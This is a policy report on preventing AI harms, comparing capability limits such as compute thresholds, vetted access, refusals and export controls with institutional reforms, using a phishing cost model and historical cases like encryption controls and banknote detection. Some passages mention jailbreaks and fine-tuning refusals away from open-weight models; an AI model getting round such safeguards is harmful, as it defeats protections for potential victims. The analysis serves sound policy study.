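# Restricting AI or Reforming Institutions: Two Ways to Prevent AI Harms

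## Where policy can act between an AI capability and a harm

Governments, companies and researchers can try to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can restrict the technology by controlling what an AI system can do, who can access it or what people may do with it. Or they can change the institution in which the harm occurs, such as by changing who bears the loss when a thief empties a bank account, how an insurer sets its premiums or how a university examines its students. A government can do both, but money and political attention are scarce, and a measure that works well against one harm may do nothing about another.

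This report distinguishes three kinds of policy. A *capability limit* restricts what an AI system can do or who can obtain it. A *use rule* leaves the tool available but forbids a particular use, such as using genetic results to price insurance. An *institutional reform* changes the rules for who gets in, who pays, at what price or in what order, regardless of the tool people use.

### One fraud in five steps

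In phishing, a criminal poses as someone the recipient trusts and sends an email to obtain a password or a payment. Suppose the criminal uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write an email to a clerk in a firm's accounts department. The email mentions a real project and an urgent deadline, and it includes a link. The clerk follows the link and types in a password, and the criminal uses the clerk's account to redirect a payment of £5,000.

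Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path to such a harm into development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more people as it becomes cheaper or others copy it. The initial harm is the first success of the criminal's plan, and the impact is whatever follows from it. In their example, the criminal breaks into an arms manufacturer's systems and sells the documents to a foreign state, and people eventually die. The distinction between initial harm and impact matters because someone can still act between the two. If the bank recovers the £5,000 the next morning, the break-in has still happened, but the firm has lost little.

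| Step | In the fraud | What can act just before it | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that writes persuasive email | Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Capability limit |
| Diffusion | The criminal gets access | Releasing the model in stages; closing abusers' accounts | Capability limit |
| Use | The criminal has the model write the email | A ban on the practice, with penalties | Use rule |
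| Initial harm | The clerk gives up the password and the payment goes out | A rule that a second employee confirms changes to bank details | Institutional reform |
| Impact | The firm is £5,000 poorer | A rule on who bears the loss | Institutional reform |

Bernardi and colleagues draw their main distinction after the second row. Measures in the first two rows modify the capability, while the rest are adaptation, which takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the damage. The distinction is modeled on climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building for a hotter world. Adaptation includes more than institutional reform. Training staff to spot phishing, or keeping their names and addresses from strangers, doesn't change any rule about who pays or who decides. Penalties are harder to place, because courts impose them after the harm, but they prevent fraud by making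 it less attractive beforehand. One reform can also act at several points. Requiring banks to refund victims, for example, gives the banks a reason to stop suspicious payments before the money leaves.

*Position* (2026) argues for treating capability control as a separate goal from alignment (roughly, getting a model to behave as people would want). It sorts capability limits into three layers: control of the training data, changes to the trained model, and guardrails around the finished system that check inputs, outputs and actions. Each layer can fail in its own ways when used alone, so the paper recommends using them together.

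One reason to act later in the chain from capability to harm is that limits on AI capabilities weaken as training costs fall and more developers can build a given system. Another is that these limits hinder beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a model stripped of its knowledge of virology, which may be less useful to a bioterrorist but is also less useful to a student or to a scientist fighting a disease.

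### What a measure at each step is worth

A rough formula makes the comparison concrete:

expected harm = people with access × share who misuse it × chance of success × loss per success

Suppose 10,000 people have access to a model that writes good phishing emails, 1% of them each attempt one fraud with it, 20% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim £5,000. (The numbers are illustrative.) That makes 100 fraudsters, 20 successful frauds and £100,000 in losses. A capability limit that halves access leaves 50 fraudsters, 10 successful frauds and £50,000 in losses. A rule that a second employee must confirm any change of bank details leaves all 100 fraudsters, but if it cuts their success rate from 20% to 5%, only five succeed and losses fall to £25,000.

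Now let a substitute appear, a rival model of the same quality that anyone can download.

| Measure | Losses with no substitute | Losses once a substitute appears |
|---|---|---|
| None | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Access halved | £50,000 | £100,000 |
| Success cut to 5% | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Both | £12,500 | £25,000 |

The limit stops helping once the people it shut out can use another model, but the confirmation rule still helps, because a phone call to check the account number works whichever model wrote the email. Some downstream defences do depend on the model. For example, a filter that looks for one developer's watermark, a hidden signature in its model's text, stops working when criminals switch to another model.

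These results depend on the inputs. Halving access halves the harm only if fraudsters lose access at the same rate as other users. If they are more determined than the average user and only 10 of the 100 drop out, losses fall only to £90,000. If the limit targets fraudsters, for example by checking identities and watching for abuse, and removes 90 of them, losses fall to £10,000. That is lower than under the confirmation rule, as long as fraudsters don't find a substitute. The formula also leaves out everything except victims' losses, including the effect on honest users who lose a tool and the hours clerks spend on the phone.

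The four terms also depend on one another. At a 20% chance of success, an attempt earns the fraudster £1,000 on average, and at 5% it earns £250. If an attempt takes £300 worth of effort, most fraudsters should give up when the chance drops to 5%, so the share who misuse the tool falls too. But if emails are cheap enough, they might instead send four times as many. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses similar quantities, including the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year and the chance that an attack succeeds, and has the same problem. An attacker can partly succeed at an early stage but leave traces, then continue with worse odds. The paper leaves modelling those dependencies to future work.

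### Harms in which nobody misuses anything

Some harms occur without misuse, and the formula misses them because it gives zero harm when the share of people who misuse the tool is zero. An insurance pool, whose members pay into a common fund that covers the losses of the few who suffer them, depends partly on nobody knowing in advance who those few will be. If insurers have an accurate and lawful prediction of each customer's losses, low-risk customers can leave for cheaper cover while the price for everyone else rises, until some of them cannot pay it. This harm results from the accuracy of the predictions and requires no fraud, theft or system malfunction.

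When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses a system unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories direct attention to the end of the causal chain, where a person misused the system or the system failed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a third category, structure, to cover this class of harm. Structure refers to the environment and incentives that a technology creates and under which people then have to act.

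Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example. On one prominent interpretation, its interlocking timetables forced governments to make fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped bring on a war that few of them wanted. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if they did contribute to the war, they did so while working as their engineers intended. For AI, Zwetsloot and Dafoe draw a parallel with nuclear deterrence. Better data processing might let one state track another's missiles and submarines. The second state, afraid of losing its ability to strike back, would then have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

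They also supply a test, which is that in a structural case, changing one agent's behaviour leaves the level of risk about the same. Fraud is not structural in this sense, because arresting one of the 100 fraudsters in the example above removes £1,000 of expected harm. But if one insurer is persuaded to ignore the predictions, its competitors take its healthiest customers and leave it with the expensive ones, and the pool is no safer than before. A capability limit could in principle still protect the pool by keeping the predictor from every insurer. But because there is no culprit to exclude, the limit would have to deny a useful and legal tool to everybody.

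The categories overlap, as the essay's best example shows. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, and a better detector would have changed little because the existing one had worked. Assigning a harm to one category is therefore not enough to identify the remedy. The categories are more useful as a reminder to ask, after any accident or crime, what made it likely.

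Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that structural remedies are difficult. Within a country, the usual obstacle is a regulator without enough money or expertise. Between countries there is no regulator, so states have to agree on how to define the problem, what limits to set, how to monitor compliance and how to punish violations. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Montreal Protocol and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that states sometimes manage this, at least for a while.

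### Safety as a property of the model

Even for plain misuse, people disagree about how much developers can achieve by working on the model itself. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor were sceptical in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether an output is safe depends on the context in which someone uses it, and that an adversary can withhold that context from the model.

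Their leading case is phishing. The text of a phishing email, typically a deadline and a link to click, is harmless without the malicious web page behind the link, and the model that writes the email has no access to that page. A model can therefore be made to refuse phishing emails only if it refuses to write any emails. On the figures used earlier, that would be a bad trade. The 100 fraudsters cause £100,000 of losses, but a blanket refusal would also take the tool away from 9,900 honest users, so it is worthwhile only if email-writing is worth less than about £10 to each of them.

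Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in other cases. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions to a model would be about synthetic biology in general. A student's homework question looks like anyone else's question. Propagandists could still use a model that refused to produce falsehoods, by having it summarise true stories and adding the misleading frame themselves. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. They conclude that defences belong mainly where attackers use the outputs. For phishing, that means email scanners and blacklists of malicious addresses, which also work on human-written fraud.

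Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so models should refuse to make them, and honest users lose nothing by the refusal. They first listed sexual images of adults made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile for many developers, since it restricts legitimate users far less than a refusal to write emails would.

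That May, Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Jural Networks*, a newsletter on AI and law, with the essay "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property". O'Keefe accepts much of the argument but objects to its generality, because some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it. Finding the right level takes case-by-case judgement, and a blanket statement that rules out one level does not help.

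The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor say explicitly that aligning models is not useless, and the exceptions they make are cases of what O'Keefe has in mind. The remaining disagreement is largely about two empirical questions, how often a request reveals its purpose and how much honest users lose when a model refuses ambiguous requests. The answers can change with the technology. A model that only drafts an email lacks the context to judge it, but an AI agent that collects the clerk's details, writes the email, builds the fake login page and then enters the stolen password has nearly all of the context. Its developer can train it to refuse that job without affecting ordinary correspondence. A careful criminal can still split the work between several models so that each handles a piece that looks harmless.

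Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also doesn't rule out all capability limits. They see an advantage in models that stay on a company's own servers, because the company can review hundreds of queries from one account, spot a pattern that isn't visible in any single query, and suspend the user. This limits who has the tool. They also concede that defences outside the model put a heavy burden on the rest of society, while the developers who profit from the model have no legal duty to share it. In the phishing example, the confirmation rule saves £75,000, but clerks outside the AI company do the work.

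### Technology as the target of law

Legal scholars made a version of this argument before language models existed. Lyria Bennett Moses points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (2003) that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device, and that most new technology creates no need for new law. Likewise, fraud by email is fraud whether a person or an AI drafted the message. Bennett Moses does not claim that old law always suffices. *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), a later article, starts from the observation that technological change often gives rise to legal problems. Bennett Moses objects to making the technology itself the target of regulation.

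UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on Positioning Australia as a Leader in Digital Economy Regulation* (2022), which Bennett Moses wrote with four colleagues, applies the objection to the European Union's draft AI Act. One article prohibited AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to injure them. Bennett Moses and colleagues ask why the prohibition should cover only AI, since if the manipulation is wrong, it is wrong by any means. They accept that risk assessments make sense for dangerous activities, but find it hard to see why only those involving AI should need one. They say the draft is limited to AI because someone had asked the European Commission for a regulation of "AI". They would rather repair the general laws on privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and administrative decisions wherever AI has exposed a gap in them.

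The regulation of legal services has one such gap. Australian professional rules bind a lawyer who uses software to advise a client, but a company that sells similar software directly to the public can escape most of them. The submission proposes similar duties and liability for both. This institutional reform would apply to any software.

UNSW Allens Hub acknowledges that writing laws that don't mention a technology has its own difficulties. Requiring cars to be "safe" is neutral but too vague to enforce, while requiring them to stop within a set time is clear but disfavours a car that spots hazards sooner and so can brake more gently. Technical standards have to be specific to be useful. The submission even names some applications of AI that it considers inappropriate outright, including criminal sentencing on purely predictive metrics and automated face identification at scale. Ruling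 these out requires rules about a technology, so the preference for general law is only a strong presumption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and argues that the law should not chase new technology at all, because forecasts of technology are so unreliable and early statutes are so open to biased enforcement and to capture by the industries they govern.

This argument is mostly an objection to badly drafted use rules. A legislature can usually improve a use rule by deleting "AI" from it, so that it bans manipulation or discriminatory pricing whether or not the seller used AI. A capability limit can't be made neutral in this way because it has to specify which systems it covers, and that line can be hard to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor remark that policymakers converged on a threshold of 10^26 training operations "rather arbitrarily". The better argument for a capability limit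 is that general law works mostly through punishment and compensation, which do little when the police can't find a fraudster or a loss is too large for anyone to compensate. In those cases, keeping the tool out of the wrong hands may justify the burden on everyone else, provided that the limit works.

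## How limits on a capability work and why they weaken

Most of the capability limits that governments and AI companies were using or debating in 2026 were compute thresholds, staged or vetted access, refusals and filters, or export controls. These limits differ in what they apply to and who must comply with them.

A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model above which its developer takes on extra duties. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and requires large developers above it to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The threshold itself only determines who has to test, report or wait. Legislators like it because a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will need before the run starts, when there is no model to test yet.

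Staged or vetted access restricts who can use a finished model. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to release in stages. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by the law firm Fenwick, explains that a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a new model before releasing it to trusted partners, and that the public usually gets it later still. Participation is formally voluntary and the developer does the vetting, but a government can pressure the developer. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, under pressure from the Trump administration, first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted.

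Refusals and filters act on single requests. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, and whoever hosts the model can run a second program that checks its inputs and outputs. Neither limit depends on users' cooperation, as long as the model runs on somebody else's computers.

Export controls restrict what sellers can transfer to foreigners, whether chips, a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) or access to a service. Politics can end these limits well before advances in technology make them ineffective. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering both advanced chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI*, the law firm Gibson Dunn said companies should plan for the rule because it expected enough of it to survive the change of government. Four months later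 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation" (quoted in Just Security).

### The falling cost of reproduction

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a limit weakens even if nobody breaks it. As hardware improves, a dollar buys more operations, and as algorithms improve, the same number of operations produces better performance. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021.

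The improvement has two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that more people can afford any given level of performance each year. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead. A limit on a fixed capability therefore applies to a handful of companies at first but eventually has to cover small firms and individuals. A limit on whichever companies are currently in the lead can continue to cover only a handful.

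How fast this happens is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale and then fitted the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta trained the models in each generation with the same recipe, so they differed mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

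At that rate, and with constant hardware prices, a developer could reproduce a $100 million training run for about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $460,000 after three. If the number of operations chips perform per dollar also doubles every two years, which Pilz and colleagues cite as the recent trend, the cost after three years drops to about $160,000.

The sixfold rate is a central estimate, with a range from no gain to fiftyfold. The estimate is fourfold from the Llama 2 models alone and 20-fold from the Llama 3.1 models, though Ho and colleagues trust the latter less. The rate may also depend on the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that saves about 10% in a small run and makes a large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han (2026), in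 *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If these gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

| Efficiency gain per year | Cost after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
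|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9× (Patel and Han, small runs) | $53 million | $28 million | $15 million |
| 4× (Ho and colleagues, Llama 2) | $25 million | $6.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 6× (Ho and colleagues, central) | $17 million | $2.8 million | $460,000 |
| 20× (Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1) | $5 million | $250,000 | $12,500 |

After three years, the lowest and highest estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the $460,000 figure alone is a poor basis for policy. All the estimates also leave out failed experiments and researchers' salaries. The leading companies now keep many of their methods secret, so outsiders don't get every gain in the year it is discovered. Still, even at the slowest rate in the table, the cost falls by 85% in three years.

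### What a compute threshold now covers

The same trend lowers the compute used to train new frontier models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer, trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, and a rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would not have covered them.

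*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the disclosure as bad news for any international agreement that relies on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might already be enough to train a dangerous model. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for the top models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26. If they did, the threshold still covers a leading developer's one or two strongest models but not the tier just below, which can be ahead of every model that existed a year before.

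Anthropic's own solution is to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOPs, which it has recommended since June, according to *Anthropic Says Most Claude Models This Year Were Trained With Under 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Co-founder Sam McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

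On the sixfold estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 15 months, so the lower threshold would cover it for roughly that long. To cover the same capability for three years, legislators would have to lower the threshold to about 5 × 10^23, which is close to what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. By a count that Bernardi and colleagues cite, 29 organisations had trained models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. Overseeing that many organisations is possible, but it is a different task from overseeing five companies.

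A threshold of 10^26 training operations misses some tools that could be dangerous. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 operations, a millionth of the threshold, and Pilz and colleagues warn that biological design tools like it could help someone develop a weapon. A training threshold also doesn't count the compute used to run a model. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), shows that AI agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more of this compute. In *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation*, Wang and Barocas (2025) argue that regulators like compute and model size because they are easy to define and measure, but that they are often poor proxies for harm. They would rather regulate applications. A threshold can still be an easy first way to sort developers without tracking harm closely, but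 it has to catch the models that matter, and 10^26 now does that badly.

### Published weights, removed safeguards and other countries

Downloading an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, is a faster way to get around a limit than reproducing a model. The developer pays for the training, and everyone else pays only for the computers to run it. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

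The delay before this happens is the time the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that scores both on one index, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. A year earlier, using a different method, it had estimated a lag of about a year. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are still some months behind.

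Three months of progress at a sixfold yearly rate cuts the compute bill by only about a third. So the companies that release these models are spending heavily or learning from the leaders, then giving the result away, rather than waiting for training to become cheap. The relevant delay for a policymaker is therefore months, rather than the three years in the table.

The measured gap between open and closed models can overstate or understate how far behind open models are. It is an average across many tests, so an open model may match a closed one on the one skill a criminal needs. But people measure the gap from the closed model's public release, and companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before, so a three-month gap now corresponds to a larger difference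 in ability.

Publishing a model's weights also defeats refusals and filters. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the filter, and Bernardi and colleagues cite research in which small teams cheaply trained the refusals away. Removing the knowledge itself from a model is harder to reverse. Some developers deliberately release models without safeguards, as the French company Mistral did to let users "test and refine moderation" themselves. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's first Llama model did in 2023, a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. Users of a closed model can't remove its safeguards, but they can look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusals.

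National borders limit all of these measures. A law that binds developers in California or Brussels doesn't bind one in a country with looser rules, and users everywhere can download what that developer publishes. Even at home, a government may struggle to stop publication. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings have left the US federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and advises legislators to design any licensing system as if they might. Export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints, according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Chips are the obvious candidate,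 since a large model is of little use without the hardware to run it.

### Encryption controls in the 1990s

The United States has tried to limit the spread of software before. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them, and in the early 1990s US law classed strong encryption as a munition. A company needed a licence to sell it abroad, and in practice could easily get one only for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. The aim was to let US intelligence agencies keep reading foreign communications. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a well-equipped agency to try them all, and each extra bit doubles the work. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

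Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon circulated in other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The controls didn't cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed its source code, carried the pages to Europe and scanned them. Foreign companies also wrote their own encryption products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States.

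Meanwhile, the permitted encryption became useless as protection. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a Netscape session encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly using about 120 ordinary workstations. The government then permitted 56-bit keys for companies that promised to build in a way for officials to recover the keys. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, found a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost under $250,000.

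American companies maintained two versions of their products and lost foreign sales to competitors with no such limit. Their customers abroad got weak security. In January 2000 the Commerce Department gave up most of the controls and let companies export retail encryption of any key length after a single review. Some of the damage outlasted the policy. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that an attacker could make modern browsers use them.

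Export controls never kept strong encryption from foreigners who were determined to get it. They probably delayed its adoption by ordinary people, who use whatever encryption their browser comes with. A few more years of readable traffic may have been very valuable to an intelligence agency, though outsiders can't check this.

Limits on AI have some protection that encryption controls never had, because frontier models are expensive to reproduce. One person could write the encryption program PGP using public mathematics, but nobody can train a frontier model alone at home. That protection ends once a developer publishes a model's weights, and the model then spreads much as PGP did.

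### The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026

The Trump administration reached its own limit on models indirectly, as Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) describes. The president first delayed an executive order on voluntary reporting, saying that it might threaten America's lead over China. A few weeks later he signed a slimmer order that explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. Then, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department put two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls. Fable 5 was the publicly available version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026).

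The order immediately barred all foreign nationals, inside the United States or abroad, from using Anthropic's two newest AI models. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. and announced within hours that it would comply. Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. A company that serves the public doesn't normally know its users' citizenship, so a ban on foreign nationals can easily lead it to cut off everyone.

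The government feared a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and competes with it, had raised the alarm. The White House and Anthropic gave conflicting accounts of what followed. The White House called the ban "a last resort", CEPA reports, while Anthropic said officials had given it a 90-minute ultimatum and no technical details. In a statement quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic also disputed that "a narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said other models on the market carried the same risks.

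The government relaxed the control on Mythos first, then on Fable, and both models were available again by 1 July, 19 days after the order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system. R Street, a free-market think tank, objects that the administration had imposed the preclearance its executive order disclaimed, with less process than the voluntary scheme.

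The order showed that a government can take a closed model out of use within hours, which it couldn't have done with an open-weight model. It is much harder to say how much the 19 days improved safety. If Anthropic was right about its competitors' models, an attacker could simply have switched to one of those, and according to Lawfare, the government had no plans to control other models with comparable hacking capabilities. If only Fable 5 had the flaw, the order kept attackers from exploiting it and left time to fix it. The government hasn't published the evidence that would settle this, or the framework it now uses to review models.

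The drawbacks are easier to see. Paying users lost a tool without notice. In *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (Axios, 2026), a technology-industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. That worked against the same administration's programme to promote American AI exports.

### What honest users lose

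A limit on a capability blocks good uses along with bad ones, a general problem that Bernardi and colleagues call the use-misuse trade-off. The severity of this trade-off depends heavily on how rare misuse is.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives a million questions about viruses, 100 of them from people who want to do harm. A filter that catches 90% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the others would stop 90 harmful questions and about 10,000 legitimate ones, or 111 legitimate questions for each harmful one. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a harmful question could contribute to an epidemic and a wrongly blocked student loses ten minutes, but not if the question might at worst lead to a £50 fraud. A better filter improves the ratio, but because harmful questions are so rare, even one that wrongly blocked only 0.1% of legitimate questions would still stop 11 of them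 for each harmful one.

Vetting can reduce the trade-off by letting a hospital laboratory or a security firm use capabilities that the public can't. But independent researchers, students and small foreign firms may never pass, because they are harder for a company to check than a large customer with a legal department. The June order excluded people by nationality, which has little to do with whether they would misuse a model.

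When a substitute appears, such as an equivalent open-weight model, both the fraudster and the blocked student can switch to it. The limit then prevents less harm, but it also burdens honest users less. The remaining burden falls on the developer that still complies, which loses customers to one that doesn't.

### The case for a limit that only delays

Defenders of capability limits can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a delay is worth having. If a capability would cause £100,000 of fraud a year, keeping it out of circulation for three months prevents £25,000 of losses, even if everyone has it afterwards. The delay may be worth far more if people use it to repair software before attackers learn of its flaws, for example, or to change an institution's rules. Pilz and colleagues emphasize this period between when a leading developer discovers a dangerous capability and when others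 can reproduce it. They want governments to require thorough testing by leading developers, and to set up ways for them to share what they find, so that the warning comes early enough to use.

A government can also keep updating the limit to follow the leading developers. They tend to reach each new capability first, so the rules will cover each new dangerous capability while only a few companies have it. Overseeing large developers therefore helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time", as Pilz and colleagues put it. Bernardi and colleagues likewise think limits on relative performance may remain feasible after limits on absolute performance have become impractical.

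In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a renewable limit. Each company would commit not to pass a set level on certain measures until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, and would then move to the next level. One of the measures was pretraining loss, which tracks how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. Kaplan welcomed the idea of common measures but saw drawbacks in this one, including that models can become more capable while their pretraining loss barely changes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because the later training had improved. A limit on loss alone would push developers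 to do more of that later training, which can cause other safety problems. Anthropic would instead test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring and how much of the research is done by AI, and would have outside evaluators work inside the companies.

Renewal works best for dangers that depend on attackers having better models than defenders. If the leaders' newest models can find and repair software flaws faster than last year's models can exploit them, the wide availability of last year's models matters less. Renewal works poorly when a capability remains dangerous even after better models appear. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so years later, and Pilz and colleagues point out that a better model may not find a cure for what a weaker one helped to design. They advise governments to prepare ways to restrict the spread of such capabilities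 in advance, because a limit imposed after the weights are public comes too late.

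## Harms that a limit on the tool can contain

Colour copiers have blocked the copying of banknotes since the 1990s, and central banks' contract for the detection technology runs to the end of 2029. Few limits on a technology last that long. Four features might explain why some do: few companies supply the tool, honest users rarely need the blocked function, the tool's output does harm by itself, and nobody can repair the loss afterwards. Banknote copying, sexual images of real people and biological weapons each have some but not all of these features, so comparing them gives some idea of what each feature contributes.

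### Copiers that refuse to copy money

Counterfeiting money once took a printing press and some training. Colour copiers, and later scanners and inkjet printers, removed the need for either. According to the US Treasury, the share of counterfeit notes found in the United States that were made with digital equipment rose from under 1% in 1995 to nearly 40% by the early 2000s.

Currency News reports that the central banks of the Group of Ten (G10), a club of large economies, set up a study group on the problem in the early 1990s. Equipment now detects two kinds of mark. The older, a pattern of small circles, has appeared on notes since about 1996. Markus Kuhn, a security researcher, found it on the ten-euro note in 2002 while experimenting with a Xerox copier that would not copy banknotes. The newer is a digital watermark, made of tiny variations in the note's artwork that people don't notice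 but software can read. Central banks put the watermark into the design, and equipment makers build a detector into their products. When the detector finds the watermark, the machine stops the job and alerts the user.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group runs the watermark system for 36 central banks and note printers. The G10 governors authorised the work in May 2000. Several leading hardware and software companies have adopted the system voluntarily, including Adobe, which built it into Photoshop. A few companies make most colour copiers, so the central banks didn't have many to persuade. Those companies also lost almost no sales, since few customers buy a copier to counterfeit money.

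Detection is unusually easy here because the central banks have marked the banknotes they want to protect, so the software doesn't have to work out what the user intends. Honest users lose little. In the United States, a designer can legally print a picture of a dollar bill if it is one-sided and much smaller or larger than the real thing, though the software may still block a scan from opening. According to CBCDG, the system doesn't track users. A related measure intrudes more on privacy. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have made many colour laser printers and copiers add a faint code of yellow dots to every page, recording the machine and the time of printing. Besides helping police trace counterfeiters, the code can help a government identify a whistleblower.

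Banknote detection makes casual copying harder, but it doesn't stop a person who is willing to use different software. GIMP, a free image editor, has no detector, and anyone could remove one because the source code is public. About 60% of the fake money that the Secret Service recovered in the United States in fiscal 2013 still came from inkjet and laser printers.

Central banks therefore also redesigned the notes. The "50" on a US fifty-dollar bill changes from copper to green as the viewer tilts it. A copier records the colour from one angle, so its copy doesn't change. This protects against fakes from any machine, including one without a detector, as long as somebody checks the note. To get notes checked, the European Central Bank changed the rules for businesses that handle cash. Keesing Technologies describes rules of September 2010 on how these businesses must authenticate and sort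 notes. Checking notes locally, soon after someone has spent them, also shows police where fakes enter circulation.

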